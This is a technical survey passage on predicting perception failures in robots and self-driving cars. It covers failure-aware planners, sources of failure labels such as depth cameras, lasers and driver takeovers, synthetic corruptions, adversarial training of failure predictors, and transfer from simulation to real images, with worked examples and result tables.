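The failure probabilities come from two stages of prediction. First, a network finds patches of the image where the robot's stereo depth estimate is probably wrong. A second model then uses only those patches to predict whether navigation will fail. Labels for the first stage's training data come from a depth camera, so only the second stage needs examples of navigation failures, which are rare. Hiding the rest of the image also makes it harder for the second stage to memorise particular places.

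If an edge had a starting failure probability of $p_0$ and the models now predict $p$, the planner updates the odds of failure:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{p/(1-p)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

If an edge starts with a 1% probability of failure, one prediction of 50% raises that probability to 50%, and a second raises it to 99%. The update counts the second prediction as new evidence, even if the same glass door caused both. Actual failures also update the odds.

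Rabiee and colleagues compared this planner with one that only counted past failures on each edge:

| Test | Tasks | Completed, with prediction | Completed, counts only | Catastrophic failures avoided, with prediction | Catastrophic failures avoided, counts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 | 3 |
| Robot on a whole floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 | 5 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 | 9 |

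The counting planner had to fail on an edge before it could learn to avoid that edge. In the real-robot tests, the differences in completed tasks were only three and four, but the larger simulation gave a similar result. A separate classifier that used whole images predicted failures about as well as the two-stage method in the training city, but much worse in a new city.

### Maps of expected performance

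Most performance maps concern *localisation*, in which a robot works out its own position. According to *Learning Camera Performance Models for Active Multi-Camera Visual Teach and Repeat* (2021), Churchill and colleagues used several drives along a route to model how well the robot could localise around it and to predict failures.

Newer methods can estimate performance at positions the robot has never visited. In *ActLoc*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) present a model that predicts how likely the camera is to localise accurately in each of 108 viewing directions from any position in a mapped building. They trained it on simulated homes and tested it on others. A planner then turns the camera towards the better views while limiting sudden rotations. Across five test homes, localisation succeeded at 24% to 53% of points along the planned paths, compared with 11% to 40% when the camera faced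 forward. They leave changing environments to future work.

*Diffusion Based Robust LiDAR Place Recognition* (2025) maps the variance of a robot's position estimates as a proxy for their error. The method estimates the position eight times from a simulated laser scan. The variance was highest in apartments with similar layouts, but the map missed some look-alike places because the estimates there could all fall in the same wrong room.

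Neither map predicts missed pedestrians. A robot can also plan without any history. The planner in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) rejects paths through parts of the current image where the robot's perception model has low competency.

### First visits and changed scenes

A record of past performance at a place cannot improve on its starting assumption until the robot has been there. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) reports a related limit in an experiment on predicting changes along a route. Memory specific to each position predicted an unseen part of the route with about 57% accuracy, no better than a method without memory, while memory shared across positions reached 90%. That experiment did not involve perception failures, but the planner by Rabiee and colleagues has an advantage similar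 to that of shared memory, because its image-based predictions apply to new places. The planner still has to see a hazard before it can predict a failure there, so it sometimes had to turn back and replan on its first visit to an area.

A long record can also make the robot slower to respond to a change. Suppose a shop installs a mirrored front that makes the detector fail on every visit, and each visit adds one observation. At three-to-one costs, the robot denies autonomy after four failures if its record was eight straight successes, and after 11 if it was 20. Giving older observations less weight would speed up the response but leave less evidence about rare failures. Matching by appearance may help if the new front no longer matches the old images, but a small change can affect the detector without affecting the match.

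Shrote and colleagues also found that, at three viewpoints, the model detected no blue chair on all six visits when the chair was present and on all six visits after they had removed it. The outputs were identical but wrong in the first case and correct in the second, so a robot without a supervisory sensor could not have used them to label its own record.

### Retrained detectors and rare hazards

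Retraining a detector can make its performance record wrong even if the street stays the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a *negative flip* as an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an update reduces the error rate from 10% to 8% by correcting five old errors in every 100 images and introducing three new ones. Three of the new detector's eight errors are then on images that the old one got right, possibly at places with good records. Gurău and colleagues store images with their observations, so engineers could rebuild the records by running the new detector on old drives, if they also kept the ground truth.

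Rare moving hazards are harder to predict because knowing the location gives little information about who will be there today. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced a driving model's camera input with stored information from earlier drives at the same location. Without seeing the current traffic, the model still scored 91.1 on the driving benchmark NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 with cameras. It drove more cautiously where dense traffic was likely. Performance fell much more on two benchmarks in which the model's actions affected what happened next. A good average score may therefore be a poor guide to how well place-based prediction works when a child runs into the road.

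Showing that failures are rare also takes many observations. With a threshold of 0.99 instead of 0.6, and a three-to-one cost ratio, the robot would need 137 straight successes at a location before offering autonomy. If one pedestrian crosses there on each daily visit, that takes four and a half months. Even then, successes with 137 adults crossing in plain view would provide little evidence about how the robot would handle a child stepping out from behind a van.

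### Decisions that change every metre

Gurău and colleagues cite research in which human drivers took up to 15 seconds to resume control of the car and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it. At 10 m/s, a car travels 150 m and 400 m in those times. But in one test with MS-CNN, the decision to offer or deny autonomy stayed the same for an average of only 1 m, little more than the average distance between frames. The longest stretch of correct predictions was 55 m, and the longest stretch of incorrect ones was 30 m. Gurău and colleagues leave the stability of the decisions to future work.

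Deciding once for each 400 m stretch would give the driver time, but it would require a different definition of failure. MS-CNN made at least one error on about half of all frames, so almost every long stretch would count as a failure. A more useful record might count only missed pedestrians close to the car's path. Planning by edges also makes decisions less frequent, because the robot can choose a detour at a junction without a driver taking over.

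## Where failure labels come from

A failure predictor learns the definition of failure used to label its training data, so engineers have to choose that definition before they collect labels. They also need a reference to compare with the primary network's output. This reference can come from people, a better sensor, the robot's own data from other moments or viewpoints, or the outcome of the task.

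### Four definitions on one scene

Suppose an image from the delivery robot shows eight parked cars and two pedestrians. The detector finds all the cars and one pedestrian, and outputs no false boxes.

One definition of failure uses average precision, the area under a class's precision-recall curve (*What's in the Black Box?*, 2022). In this image, average precision is 1 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians, so the mean (mAP) is 0.75. Rahman and colleagues counted a group of frames as a failure if its mAP was below 0.4, and by that limit this image is a success. Keser and Knoll object that averaging can hide a single missed object, so they count any missed object as a failure. TRIM, a monitor for laser scans, counts only missed road users in a corridor ahead of the car. A fourth definition counts a wrong decision by the planner as a failure.

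The labels depend on where the missed pedestrian is standing:

| Missed pedestrian | mAP below 0.4 | Any missed object | Missed object in the path | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the far pavement | success | failure | success | success |
| In the path, beside the detected pedestrian | success | failure | failure | success |
| Alone in the path | success | failure | failure | failure |

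In the second case, the robot brakes for the pedestrian it detected, so missing the other one makes no difference. Both definitions based on missed objects also ignore false boxes, even if a false box makes the robot brake unnecessarily.

*Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, a 2023 paper on evaluating perception by its effect on planning, gives an example of a perception error that leads to the right decision. A car approaching a traffic cone has a two in three chance of hitting it, so it should brake hard. The faulty perception output makes a collision look almost certain, and the car still brakes hard. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) scores errors by *regret*, how much worse the robot's choice was than the best one available. In a small test, a robot had to head for one flag if there was an obstacle and for another if there was none. Regret was high when an obstacle was deliberately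 hidden or invented, and low in normal runs.

Total error can be a poor predictor of such outcomes. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), a simulated agent planned with a model that had noise added to one variable. Of 240 runs with the same noise level, 197 succeeded, 35 ended in a hazard and 8 ran out of time. The outcome depended on whether the noise changed the agent's belief when it had to choose, which the total error did not show.

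Labels based on decisions apply only to one planner. A pedestrian missed at 6 m may not matter to a robot at walking pace, but could matter to the same robot with a faster controller. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) separates detecting a failure from judging its effect on the task. One module detects the perception failure, another generates plausible versions of the true scene, and a third estimates the risk to the task.

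### Labels from people

Annotators usually mark objects, and software then identifies failures by comparing the annotators' boxes with the detector's. Keser and Knoll, for example, count an annotated object as missed unless it matches a detection of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5. The same annotations can therefore provide failure labels for any later detector.

People can also judge failures directly. For *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), researchers looked at plots of the real and predicted paths of road users and marked the errors that mattered to the car. They labelled the errors by hand so that the labels would not favour any of the detection methods they were comparing.

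Hand labelling doesn't scale well. A camera taking 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a fleet may have hundreds of cars with several cameras each. Rabiee and Biswas add that a predictor trained on hand labels will be accurate only in the kinds of environment people have labelled.

### Comparing the output with a better estimate

Rabiee and Biswas describe two ways for a robot to collect samples of its own perception errors. One uses a *supervisory sensor*, a more accurate sensor that the robot carries while collecting data. If $\hat x_t$ is the primary network's estimate at time $t$ and $\hat x'_t$ is the estimate from the supervisory sensor, the error is approximately

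$$e_t \approx \hat x_t - \hat x'_t.$$

The other way uses later, better estimates. A robot that watches a scene for several seconds can revise its estimate of how the scene looked at the start. Let $\hat x_{t-\delta\mid t}$ be the revised estimate, made at time $t$, of the state at the earlier time $t-\delta$. A function $H$ then calculates what that state should have become by time $t$:

$$e_t \approx \hat x_t - H(\hat x_{t-\delta\mid t}).$$

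Suppose the delivery robot has tracked a bollard for five seconds and estimates that it was 8 m away at the start. The robot has since driven 5 m towards it, so the bollard should now be 3 m away. If the newest image gives 4.2 m, the estimated error is 1.2 m, which counts as a failure because it exceeds the 1 m tolerance.

Both methods assume that the reference is close to the truth. Robots don't need the reference during normal operation, so a company can fit expensive sensors to a few robots, train the predictor on their data, and use it on all of its robots. The reference can also be a slow algorithm that processes the same camera images after the drive.

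### Depth cameras, stereo pairs and lasers

Rabiee and Biswas, in *IVOA*, used a Kinect depth camera to label the errors of a stereo vision system that detects obstacles. The software goes through a grid of points on the ground ahead of the robot. For each point, it checks whether the stereo system and the Kinect find the ground clear within 10 cm. It then cuts out the patch of the left camera's image around that point and gives it one of four labels:

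| | Stereo system: clear | Stereo system: obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Kinect: clear** | correct, no obstacle | false obstacle |
| **Kinect: obstacle** | missed obstacle | correct, obstacle |

This labeling method separates errors that could cause a collision from those that only make the robot stop. It also produces about 6 million labeled patches from 1.4 km of driving. Far fewer of these are independent examples, because a puddle that stays in view for two seconds appears in 60 frames.

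Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so the researchers could collect outdoor labels only when there was little sun. The training data may therefore contain few of the errors that strong sunlight causes.

In the forest flights by Daftry and colleagues, the reference was a stereo pair fixed beside the drone's single camera. Without it, people would have had to mark obstacles in every frame of several hours of video. But the stereo pair is also made up of cameras, so darkness or glare can affect both the reference and the drone's own depth map.

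A laser scanner is less sensitive to lighting than a camera. Gurău and colleagues used laser detections as ground truth in Milton Keynes and checked them on images with 3,627 hand-labelled pedestrians. For each image, they scored one camera detector against the human labels and then against the laser detections. The two scores were strongly correlated, but on some images the detector scored well against the human labels and badly against the laser detections because the laser had missed pedestrians that the camera found.

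### From reprojection error to a training map

Rabiee and Biswas (2020), in *IV-SLAM*, used consistency over time to label errors in *visual SLAM*, in which a robot builds a map of its surroundings while working out its own position in it. The system picks out distinctive points in each image, such as corners, and matches them with points on the map. From its estimate of the camera's pose, it can calculate where each map point should appear in the image. The *reprojection error* $\epsilon$ is the difference between where the point appears and where it should. Dividing by the expected noise gives a cost for each point,

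$$c = \epsilon^\top \Sigma^{-1} \epsilon.$$

If a corner appears 3 pixels to the right of and 4 pixels below its expected position, and the standard deviation is 2 pixels in each direction, the squared error divided by the variance is (9 + 16)/4 = 6.25.

These costs are meaningful only if the estimated camera pose is roughly right. If most of the matched points lie on the robot's moving shadow, the system may choose a pose that fits the shadow, giving the shadow's points small errors and the points on a solid wall large ones. Rabiee and Biswas therefore compare each pose with one from a separate laser-based mapping system. They divide the squared difference by the laser system's covariance and apply a statistical test at the 5% level. Frames above the test's limit, which is about 12.6 for a pose with six numbers, get no labels.

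In the remaining frames, a Gaussian process fills in error values between the matched points, producing a map of expected error for the whole image. A network learns to predict this map from the image alone, ignoring areas where the Gaussian process is too uncertain.

During operation, the SLAM system takes fewer points from areas with a high predicted cost and limits how strongly each point can affect the estimated pose. The predicted cost ranges from 0 to 1, and the limit for a point with a cost of 0.5 is a third of the limit for a point with a cost of 0. The table compares the original system, ORB-SLAM, with the new version.

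| Data | Measure | ORB-SLAM | IV-SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot on a campus | Mean distance between tracking failures | 357 m | 621 m |
| Real robot on a campus | Translation error | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Simulated city | Mean distance between tracking failures | 313 m | 450 m |
| EuRoC drone flights | Translation error | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| KITTI driving data | Translation error | 0.77% | 0.77% |

On the real robot, the distance between failures was 74% longer with IV-SLAM than with ORB-SLAM. The training and test data together covered only a little more than 7 km, so this result is based on few failures. Even if all of it had been test data, there would have been about 20 failures with ORB-SLAM and 11 with IV-SLAM. IV-SLAM showed no average gain on KITTI, where ORB-SLAM never lost track. On EuRoC, one of the 11 flights accounted for about 70% of the improvement. IV-SLAM also failed more often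 than ORB-SLAM on two simulated drives with fast turns, where it rejected unreliable points but couldn't find enough others to replace them.

### Disagreement between frames and views

An object detector often finds a car in one frame and loses it in the next. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, used these gaps to find missed objects without human labels. A tracker follows each detected object from frame to frame. If the tracker predicts a car where the detector outputs no matching box, the detector may have missed one. The researchers compared the two images of a stereo pair in a similar way, by shifting each box from the right image to its expected position in the left one.

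A disagreement can also arise because the tracker drifted or the box in the other image was false. A second classifier therefore uses features such as the position, size and overlap of the boxes to identify the real misses. The table shows the method's average precision in identifying real misses on KITTI. The classifier had trained only on video game images.

| Detector | Over time, all disagreements | Over time, filtered | Between views, all disagreements | Between views, filtered |
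|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

These scores cover only the disagreements, so they don't measure how many missed objects caused no disagreement. For RRC, the most accurate detector, the comparison over time flagged 1,335 misses and the comparison between views flagged 1,509, but only 493 were flagged by both. With so little overlap, there were probably many more that neither found. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't find an object that the detector never detects. If the delivery robot's network misses a thin chain in every frame and in both views, its outputs are consistent, and a predictor trained on these labels would learn to treat such images as successes.

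### Labels from the outcome of the task

Failure labels can also come from later events. If a safety driver takes over, the preceding images could be labelled as failures. But drivers may take over for reasons unrelated to perception, and they may not take over when the robot misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement.

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) used a related label that requires no takeovers. Their model predicted the steering angle and speed from video while a person drove. A moment counted as a failure if either prediction differed too much from what the driver did. They trained the failure predictor on labels covering the next two seconds, so that it could warn the driver in advance.

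The table shows the reported gain in safety for each of the three definitions of failure tested. The gain comes from using the predictor to choose which 25% of the time a person should drive, compared with handing over at regular intervals.

| Steering limit | Speed limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2 km/h | 19% |
| 7° | 3 km/h | 65% |
| 10° | 5 km/h | 154% |

Hecker and colleagues suggest that noise in the recorded steering and speed matters more under the strict definition. The number of failures may also explain part of the difference. If half of all moments count as failures, a person driving 25% of the time can prevent at most half of them, but if only 10% do, the same person could prevent them all if the predictor were perfect.

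A model can also differ from a human driver without making a mistake. The model was not given the car's destination, so it could predict a left turn where the driver turned right. The researchers largely attribute its especially frequent failures at intersections to this missing information. A predictor trained on these labels would learn to warn of intersections even where the model's choice was safe.

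### Data the primary network has not seen

Labels should come from images that were not used to train the primary network. The network makes few errors on its training images, so labels from them would teach the predictor that difficult scenes are safe. Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 video sequences into three equal parts, using one to train the driving model, one to train the failure predictor and one to test both. Keser and Knoll used 60% of the KITTI images for the detector, 20% for the predictor and 20% for testing.

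Setting images aside leaves the primary network with less training data. Classical algorithms such as ORB-SLAM avoid this problem because they do not learn from images, so any recording can provide labels. The predictor still needs separate test data, so Rabiee and Biswas reserve whole drives for testing.

Even with suitable data, failures may be rare. One remedy is to give them more weight in training. Keser and Knoll multiply the loss on each failure by the number of successes divided by the number of failures. With 50 failures and 950 successes, the weight is 19. This also inflates the predicted probabilities. In this example, an image with a true failure probability of 5% would get a score of 50%. The scores need correcting before a robot can use them as probabilities.

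Another remedy is to learn from errors that don't cause a failure. Points on the robot's moving shadow often have large reprojection errors, but tracking continues if there are enough good points elsewhere. IV-SLAM can therefore learn from ordinary frames that shadows are unreliable, before a shadow fills most of the image and tracking fails. This works only if serious failures have the same causes as these errors.

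Retraining the primary network makes its failure labels out of date. Engineers can replace them by running the new network on stored images, if they kept the annotations or laser data. Labels based on takeovers can't be updated this way, because the new network might have driven differently and never reached the same situation. If engineers add the old failures to the primary network's training data, those images are no longer useful for labelling, and the predictor needs new ones.

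### When the labels are wrong

If the detector and the annotators both overlook the same object, the image is labeled a success. An alarm on that image is correct but counts as false. Keser and Knoll attribute some of their false alarms on KITTI to missing annotations, such as those for distant vehicles and a bicycle. However, the detector had found the unannotated objects in those examples, so the examples don't show that the alarms were correct.

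Errors in the supervisory sensor are more dangerous when they occur on the same inputs as the primary network's errors. If both measure the distance to the wall behind a glass door instead of to the door itself, their measurements match and the example is labeled a success, so the predictor learns to treat glass doors as safe.

Suppose the delivery robot's network fails on 50 of 1,000 images, but only 40 of the failures are labelled. The monitor flags 32 of those 40, as well as 95 of the 950 correct outputs. In one case, annotators missed the other 10 failures at random, and the monitor flags 8 of them. In another, the 10 unlabelled failures are all images of glass doors, and the monitor has learned to flag none of them.

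| | Overlooked at random | Glass doors |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate according to the labels | 20% | 20% |
| True miss rate | 20% | 36% |
| Share of alarms that are correct, according to the labels | 24% | 25% |
| True share of alarms that are correct | 30% | 25% |

The measured miss rate is the same in both cases, so the labels can't reveal that the monitor misses every glass door. More data from the same two sensors would not help. Engineers would need a reference that can detect glass, such as images checked by people who know where the doors are.

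A supervisory sensor can also mistakenly label correct outputs as failures. These errors matter more as the primary network improves. If the sensor mislabels 2% of correct outputs, a set of 1,000 images with 50 real failures will also have 19 false failure labels. If a better network fails on only 5 of the 1,000 images, there will be about 20 false failure labels, and at least four out of five failure labels will be wrong.

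## Training on synthetic corruptions and simulation

Even on images held out from training, a good primary network may produce too few failures to train a failure predictor. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026) monitored a network that outlines instruments in robotic surgery videos. On 825 clean test frames, only 14 outlines had an IoU below 0.5, the threshold for failure. Keser and Knoll had a similar problem after fine-tuning DETR on KITTI, because the detector then made errors in few frames.

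Engineers can create failures by corrupting real images, rendering scenes in a simulator or using a generative model. This avoids holding out more images, which would weaken the primary network.

### From a clean image to a failure label

The procedure is much the same for all of these sources:

1. Take labelled images that the primary network did not train on.
2. Corrupt each image at several strengths, or create new scenes with known contents.
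3. Run the primary network on the results without changing its weights.
4. Compare each output with the truth and label it a success or a failure.
5. Train the failure predictor on these labels.

Blurring a photograph doesn't change the true distance to the objects in it, so the original distance measurement is still correct. Suppose a bollard is 2 m away and a delivery robot's network estimates the distance as 2.3 m from the clean image, 2.6 m with light blur and 3.4 m with heavy blur. With a tolerance of 1 m, the first two estimates are successes and the third is a failure, all from one photograph.

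Many studies take their corruptions from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which defines 15 types, including noise, blur, fog, brightness changes and compression, each at five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the corrupted images for testing and discouraged training on them, partly because researchers had already found that a network fine-tuned on one type of blur may not perform well on another. Dario and colleagues, for example, used five of the corruptions only to test their runway monitors.

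The fog in that benchmark is a random texture that ignores distance. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, instead estimated the depth of each pixel in KITTI images. In their fog, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object at distance $d$ (in metres) is

$$e^{-0.06\,s\,d},$$

where $s$ is the fog's strength from 0 to 1. At full strength, this is 70% at 6 m, 30% at 20 m and 5% at 50 m. They kept the original annotations, so a car that the fog hides completely still counts as missed.

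Li and colleagues tested three detectors on the same edited images and set a minimum F1 score. With half-strength fog and the lowest light, only the detector that had done best on clean images scored below the minimum. Using one detector's results to judge which weather another could handle raised the share of wrong decisions from 0.95% to 34.5%. Failure labels made from edited images, like real ones, therefore apply to only one primary network.

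### Attacks on small regions

Corruptions damage an image without regard to the network that will process it. An *adversarial attack* uses the network's own gradients to find a tiny change that causes an error. Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering Failures*, used such attacks to train ObsNet, which predicts the errors of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They changed each image $x$ to

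$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})\,\Omega(x).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the primary network's loss, $\varepsilon$ is a small step, and $\Omega$ is 1 inside a randomly shaped region and 0 elsewhere. Every pixel in the region shifts slightly in the direction that increases the loss, which tends to make the primary network mislabel the region. ObsNet takes as input the image and the primary network's activations and output, and learns to mark the mislabelled pixels.

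The table shows the AUROC for finding mislabelled pixels and unfamiliar objects.

| Test images | Trained without attacks | Trained with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Real streets with animals pasted in | 0.891 | 0.909 |
| Simulated streets with unusual objects | 0.897 | 0.927 |
| Real streets with motorcycles and trains | 0.817 | 0.828 |

The test images contained no attacks, so ObsNet can't have improved just by recognising them. But the gain was smallest on the only test set in which the unfamiliar objects were really in the scene. On that set, Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes did about as well, at 0.826, although ObsNet was 21 times faster. The shape of the attacked region also mattered. On the images with pasted animals, attacking every pixel gave an AUROC of only 0.895.

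Besnier and colleagues also tried training the primary network itself on attacked images. Its average IoU fell from 49.6% to 41.6% on the data set used for the pasted animals. Training a separate predictor avoids that drop.

Failures caused by attacks may differ from those a robot meets in use. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a simulated car with a physical one and found that attacks corrupted virtual images much more easily than real ones. The resulting failures did not correlate with failures in the real world.

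### Rendered and generated scenes

A simulator has the exact position of every object, so it can provide the true depth of every pixel. Rabiee and Biswas used simulated depth in this way when they compared a trained predictor with an ensemble. A simulator can also show a child running out from behind a van without endangering anyone. But it can only show what its designers included, so if nobody has modelled a thin chain across a path, the predictor will get no examples of failures caused by one.

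Generative models need less modelling by hand. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) gave an image generator a map of which pixels should show road, cars, people and so on. They changed the weather by adding a phrase such as "in fog" to the text prompt, and used the map as ground truth. The labels are right only if the generator follows the map. If it leaves out a pedestrian who is on the map, a network that correctly finds nobody there is labelled as having failed.

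Most generated images may not cause failures. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) guided a generator towards images that would make an object detector fail, and 6.58% of the generated images caused a failure. That rate matches 5 of the 76 images in the paper's test of realism. The test found no significant difference in realism between images that caused failures and the rest, but five failures are too few to rule one out.

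*FailureGen* (2026) starts from recordings of a robot failing at a task. It uses a world model, a network that generates video of the results of a robot's actions, to transfer the motion from a failed run into the setting of a successful one. In a preliminary comparison, adding the generated videos to the training data raised a failure detector's average precision from 0.41 to 0.51, and the detector found 33 of 36 failures instead of 28. This approach can put a known type of failure in many new settings, but it needs a recording of that type first.

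### The corruption shortcut

The main objection to manufactured failures is that a predictor can learn to recognise corruption instead of error. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that the accuracy of four detectors fell steadily as most corruptions became more severe. If a detector fails on nearly every corrupted image and succeeds on nearly every clean one, recognising corruption is almost the same task as predicting error.

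Suppose the delivery robot's engineers build a predictor that flags every corrupted image and no clean ones. They test it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted images, once with severe corruption and once with mild.

| Test images | Clean: right / wrong | Corrupted: right / wrong | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and severely corrupted | 980 / 20 | 50 / 950 | 2% | 5% | 0.97 |
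| Clean and mildly corrupted | 980 / 20 | 600 / 400 | 5% | 38% | 0.79 |
| Severely corrupted only | – | 50 / 950 | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Clean only | 980 / 20 | – | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

The predictor looks excellent in the first row, but its output gives no information about errors beyond whether the image is corrupted. Testing on clean and corrupted images separately reveals this. On a clear day, the robot would get no warning when its network missed a thin chain.

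Even when every test image is corrupted, a failure predictor can score well by measuring only the severity of the corruption. If half the images are mildly corrupted and half severely, and the network fails on 10% of the mild ones and 90% of the severe ones, a score that measures only severity has an AUROC of 0.90 on the full set but 0.50 within either severity level. A strict test therefore compares failures and successes with the same type and severity of corruption.

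Some published scores are meant to measure how well a method detects corrupted input. *REDACT* (2026), a method for walking robots, reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.95 for telling corrupted depth images from clean ones. Those figures don't show how well it would predict a perception failure. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends testing against a classifier's actual failures instead of substitutes such as shifts in the data.

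*EgoOddball* (2026) tested a novelty score on 20 recordings of robot tasks, half of them failures. Stronger blur and occlusion raised the score but made it worse at separating failed runs from successful ones.

*Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) reports a score that was, on average, 2.9 to 5.9 times higher on images where corruption had turned a right answer into a wrong one than on images where it had not affected the answer. The difference was statistically significant at every severity, but averages do not show how much the two groups' scores overlapped.

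Pham and colleagues tested for the shortcut directly. Their predictor uses 22 measurements, including the network's confidence, the shape of the outlined instruments, changes between frames, and blur. They applied six types of corruption at five severities and counted an IoU below 0.75 as a failure. On corrupted frames alone, the predictor's AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.594 for the entropy of the network's output.

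The AUROC of 0.946 covers all severities combined. At any one severity, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86, so the predictor had learned something about errors, but differences in severity probably account for part of the higher figure. The miss rate also varied with severity. With a single threshold that gave a 10% miss rate overall, the predictor missed 50.5% of failures at the mildest severity and 5.2% at the strongest.

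Engineers can make the shortcut less useful by training mainly on corruption severities at which the network is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The predictor then has to learn what separates the network's correct outputs from its errors.

### Corruptions missing from the training data

A predictor may also learn the particular corruptions in its training set. Pham and colleagues checked this by leaving out some of them:

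| Predictor's training data | Test data | Predictor's AUROC | Entropy's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frames only | All corruptions | 0.753 | 0.465 |
| Five types of corruption | The sixth type | 0.814 | 0.481 |
| The three mildest severities | The two strongest | 0.831 | 0.408 |
| All types and severities | All corruptions | 0.827 | 0.465 |

Leaving the tested corruption type out of training lowered the AUROC by only 0.013 on average. But some types are similar. When the test used Gaussian blur, for example, the training data still contained motion blur. The test frames also came from only three recordings. When the researchers accounted for this on clean frames, the 95% interval for the predictor's AUROC ran from 0.69 to 0.99.

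The predictor lost its advantage over entropy when it was applied, without retraining, to a different primary network, the general-purpose segmentation network SAM2. Its AUROC was 0.930, compared with 0.988 for entropy. SAM2 failed on about half the frames but was usually uncertain when it did, so entropy, the simpler error proxy, worked better.

Li and colleagues tested transfer to new frames from drives that were already in their training data. Given a clear image and results from similar frames, their method correctly predicted whether a detector would meet the requirement in 77.8% of weather settings. Predictions based on the drive's average result were correct in 66.0%. After four tests on the new frame, the method's accuracy rose to 82.0%, but it still wrongly predicted that the detector would meet the requirement in 16% of the settings where it fell short. All the weather was synthetic,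 and they leave open how the method would perform in natural weather on new routes.

### From simulation to real images

Predictors trained in simulation often do much worse on real images. *TIMID* (2026) detects mistakes in videos of robots carrying out tasks. TIMID and four other models were trained on synthetic videos and tested on real ones without further training, and all five did worse on the real videos. TIMID's average precision on these was 46%, compared with 13% to 16% for the others, but its average recall was only 19%.

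Adding simulated data can make a failure detector worse. In *I-FailSense* (2025), a detector trained only in simulation struggled to recognise real failures. Training the final detection stage only on real failures gave the best results, although earlier training in simulation still helped the underlying model. *I-FailSense* suggests that real scenes were harder because they had more distracting objects and less stable viewpoints.

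Transfer can also succeed. The missed-car filter by Ramanagopal and colleagues transferred from video games to KITTI. It used measurements of bounding boxes, which may differ less between a game and a real street than pixels do.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, explain why good results on synthetic images can't guarantee good results on real ones. If some real images lie outside the range of the synthetic data, a flexible enough classifier can be right on every synthetic image and wrong on every real image outside that range. No test on synthetic images can rule this out, however many or realistic they are. A guarantee is possible if the classifier and the true label probabilities can't change abruptly between similar images. The guarantee then depends on how many real images lie close to synthetic ones.

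Researchers deliberately built a classifier that works on generated images but fails on real ones, using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs. It was wrong on at most 0.5% of the generated images and on 99.25% of the real ones. Networks trained in the ordinary way did not behave like this, and those that made fewer errors on generated images also tended to make fewer on real ones. A failure predictor is also a classifier, with success and failure as its two classes, so it also needs to be tested on real failures.

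### Relative difficulty and failure rates

Simulation is more dependable for comparing primary networks. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel, using both the standard corruptions and photographs taken in bad weather. Across networks, the correlation between average scores on the two was 0.76. Loiseau and colleagues made a similar comparison with generated scenes and 40 networks. The table gives the correlations with real performance for individual conditions.

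| Real condition | Standard corruptions | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Fog | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Night | 0.27 | 0.85 |

The studies used different sets of networks, so the columns are only roughly comparable. The standard set has no night corruption, so Agnihotri and colleagues used its brightness corruption instead. For fog, Loiseau and colleagues also found correlations of 0.82 with a physics-based simulator and 0.89 with a larger image generator. The weak result for standard fog may therefore reflect its crude texture more than a general limit on simulating fog.

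These correlations can help an engineer choose between two networks for use in snow, but they do not show how often either will fail. If every network failed exactly twice as often in real snow as in synthetic snow, the correlation would still be 1.

The failure rate in deployment also depends on how common each condition $c$ is:

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{failure}\mid c).$$

Suppose the delivery robot's network fails on 1% of images in clear weather, 5% in light fog and 60% in dense fog. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it fails on 22% of images. In a town where 95% of images are clear, 4.5% have light fog and 0.5% have dense fog, it fails on about 1.5%. If the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, it fails on about 4.6%.

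Weather records can help estimate how common each condition is, but they can't show whether the network fails on 60% of images in real dense fog. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) combines synthetic images with a small number of real labelled ones, and its bounds favour synthetic data that closely match the real distribution. For the delivery robot, the real images would have to include clear days, because most of its images are taken on clear days and corrupting images cannot reproduce failures such as an overlooked chain.

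## Calibration and statistical guarantees for failure probabilities

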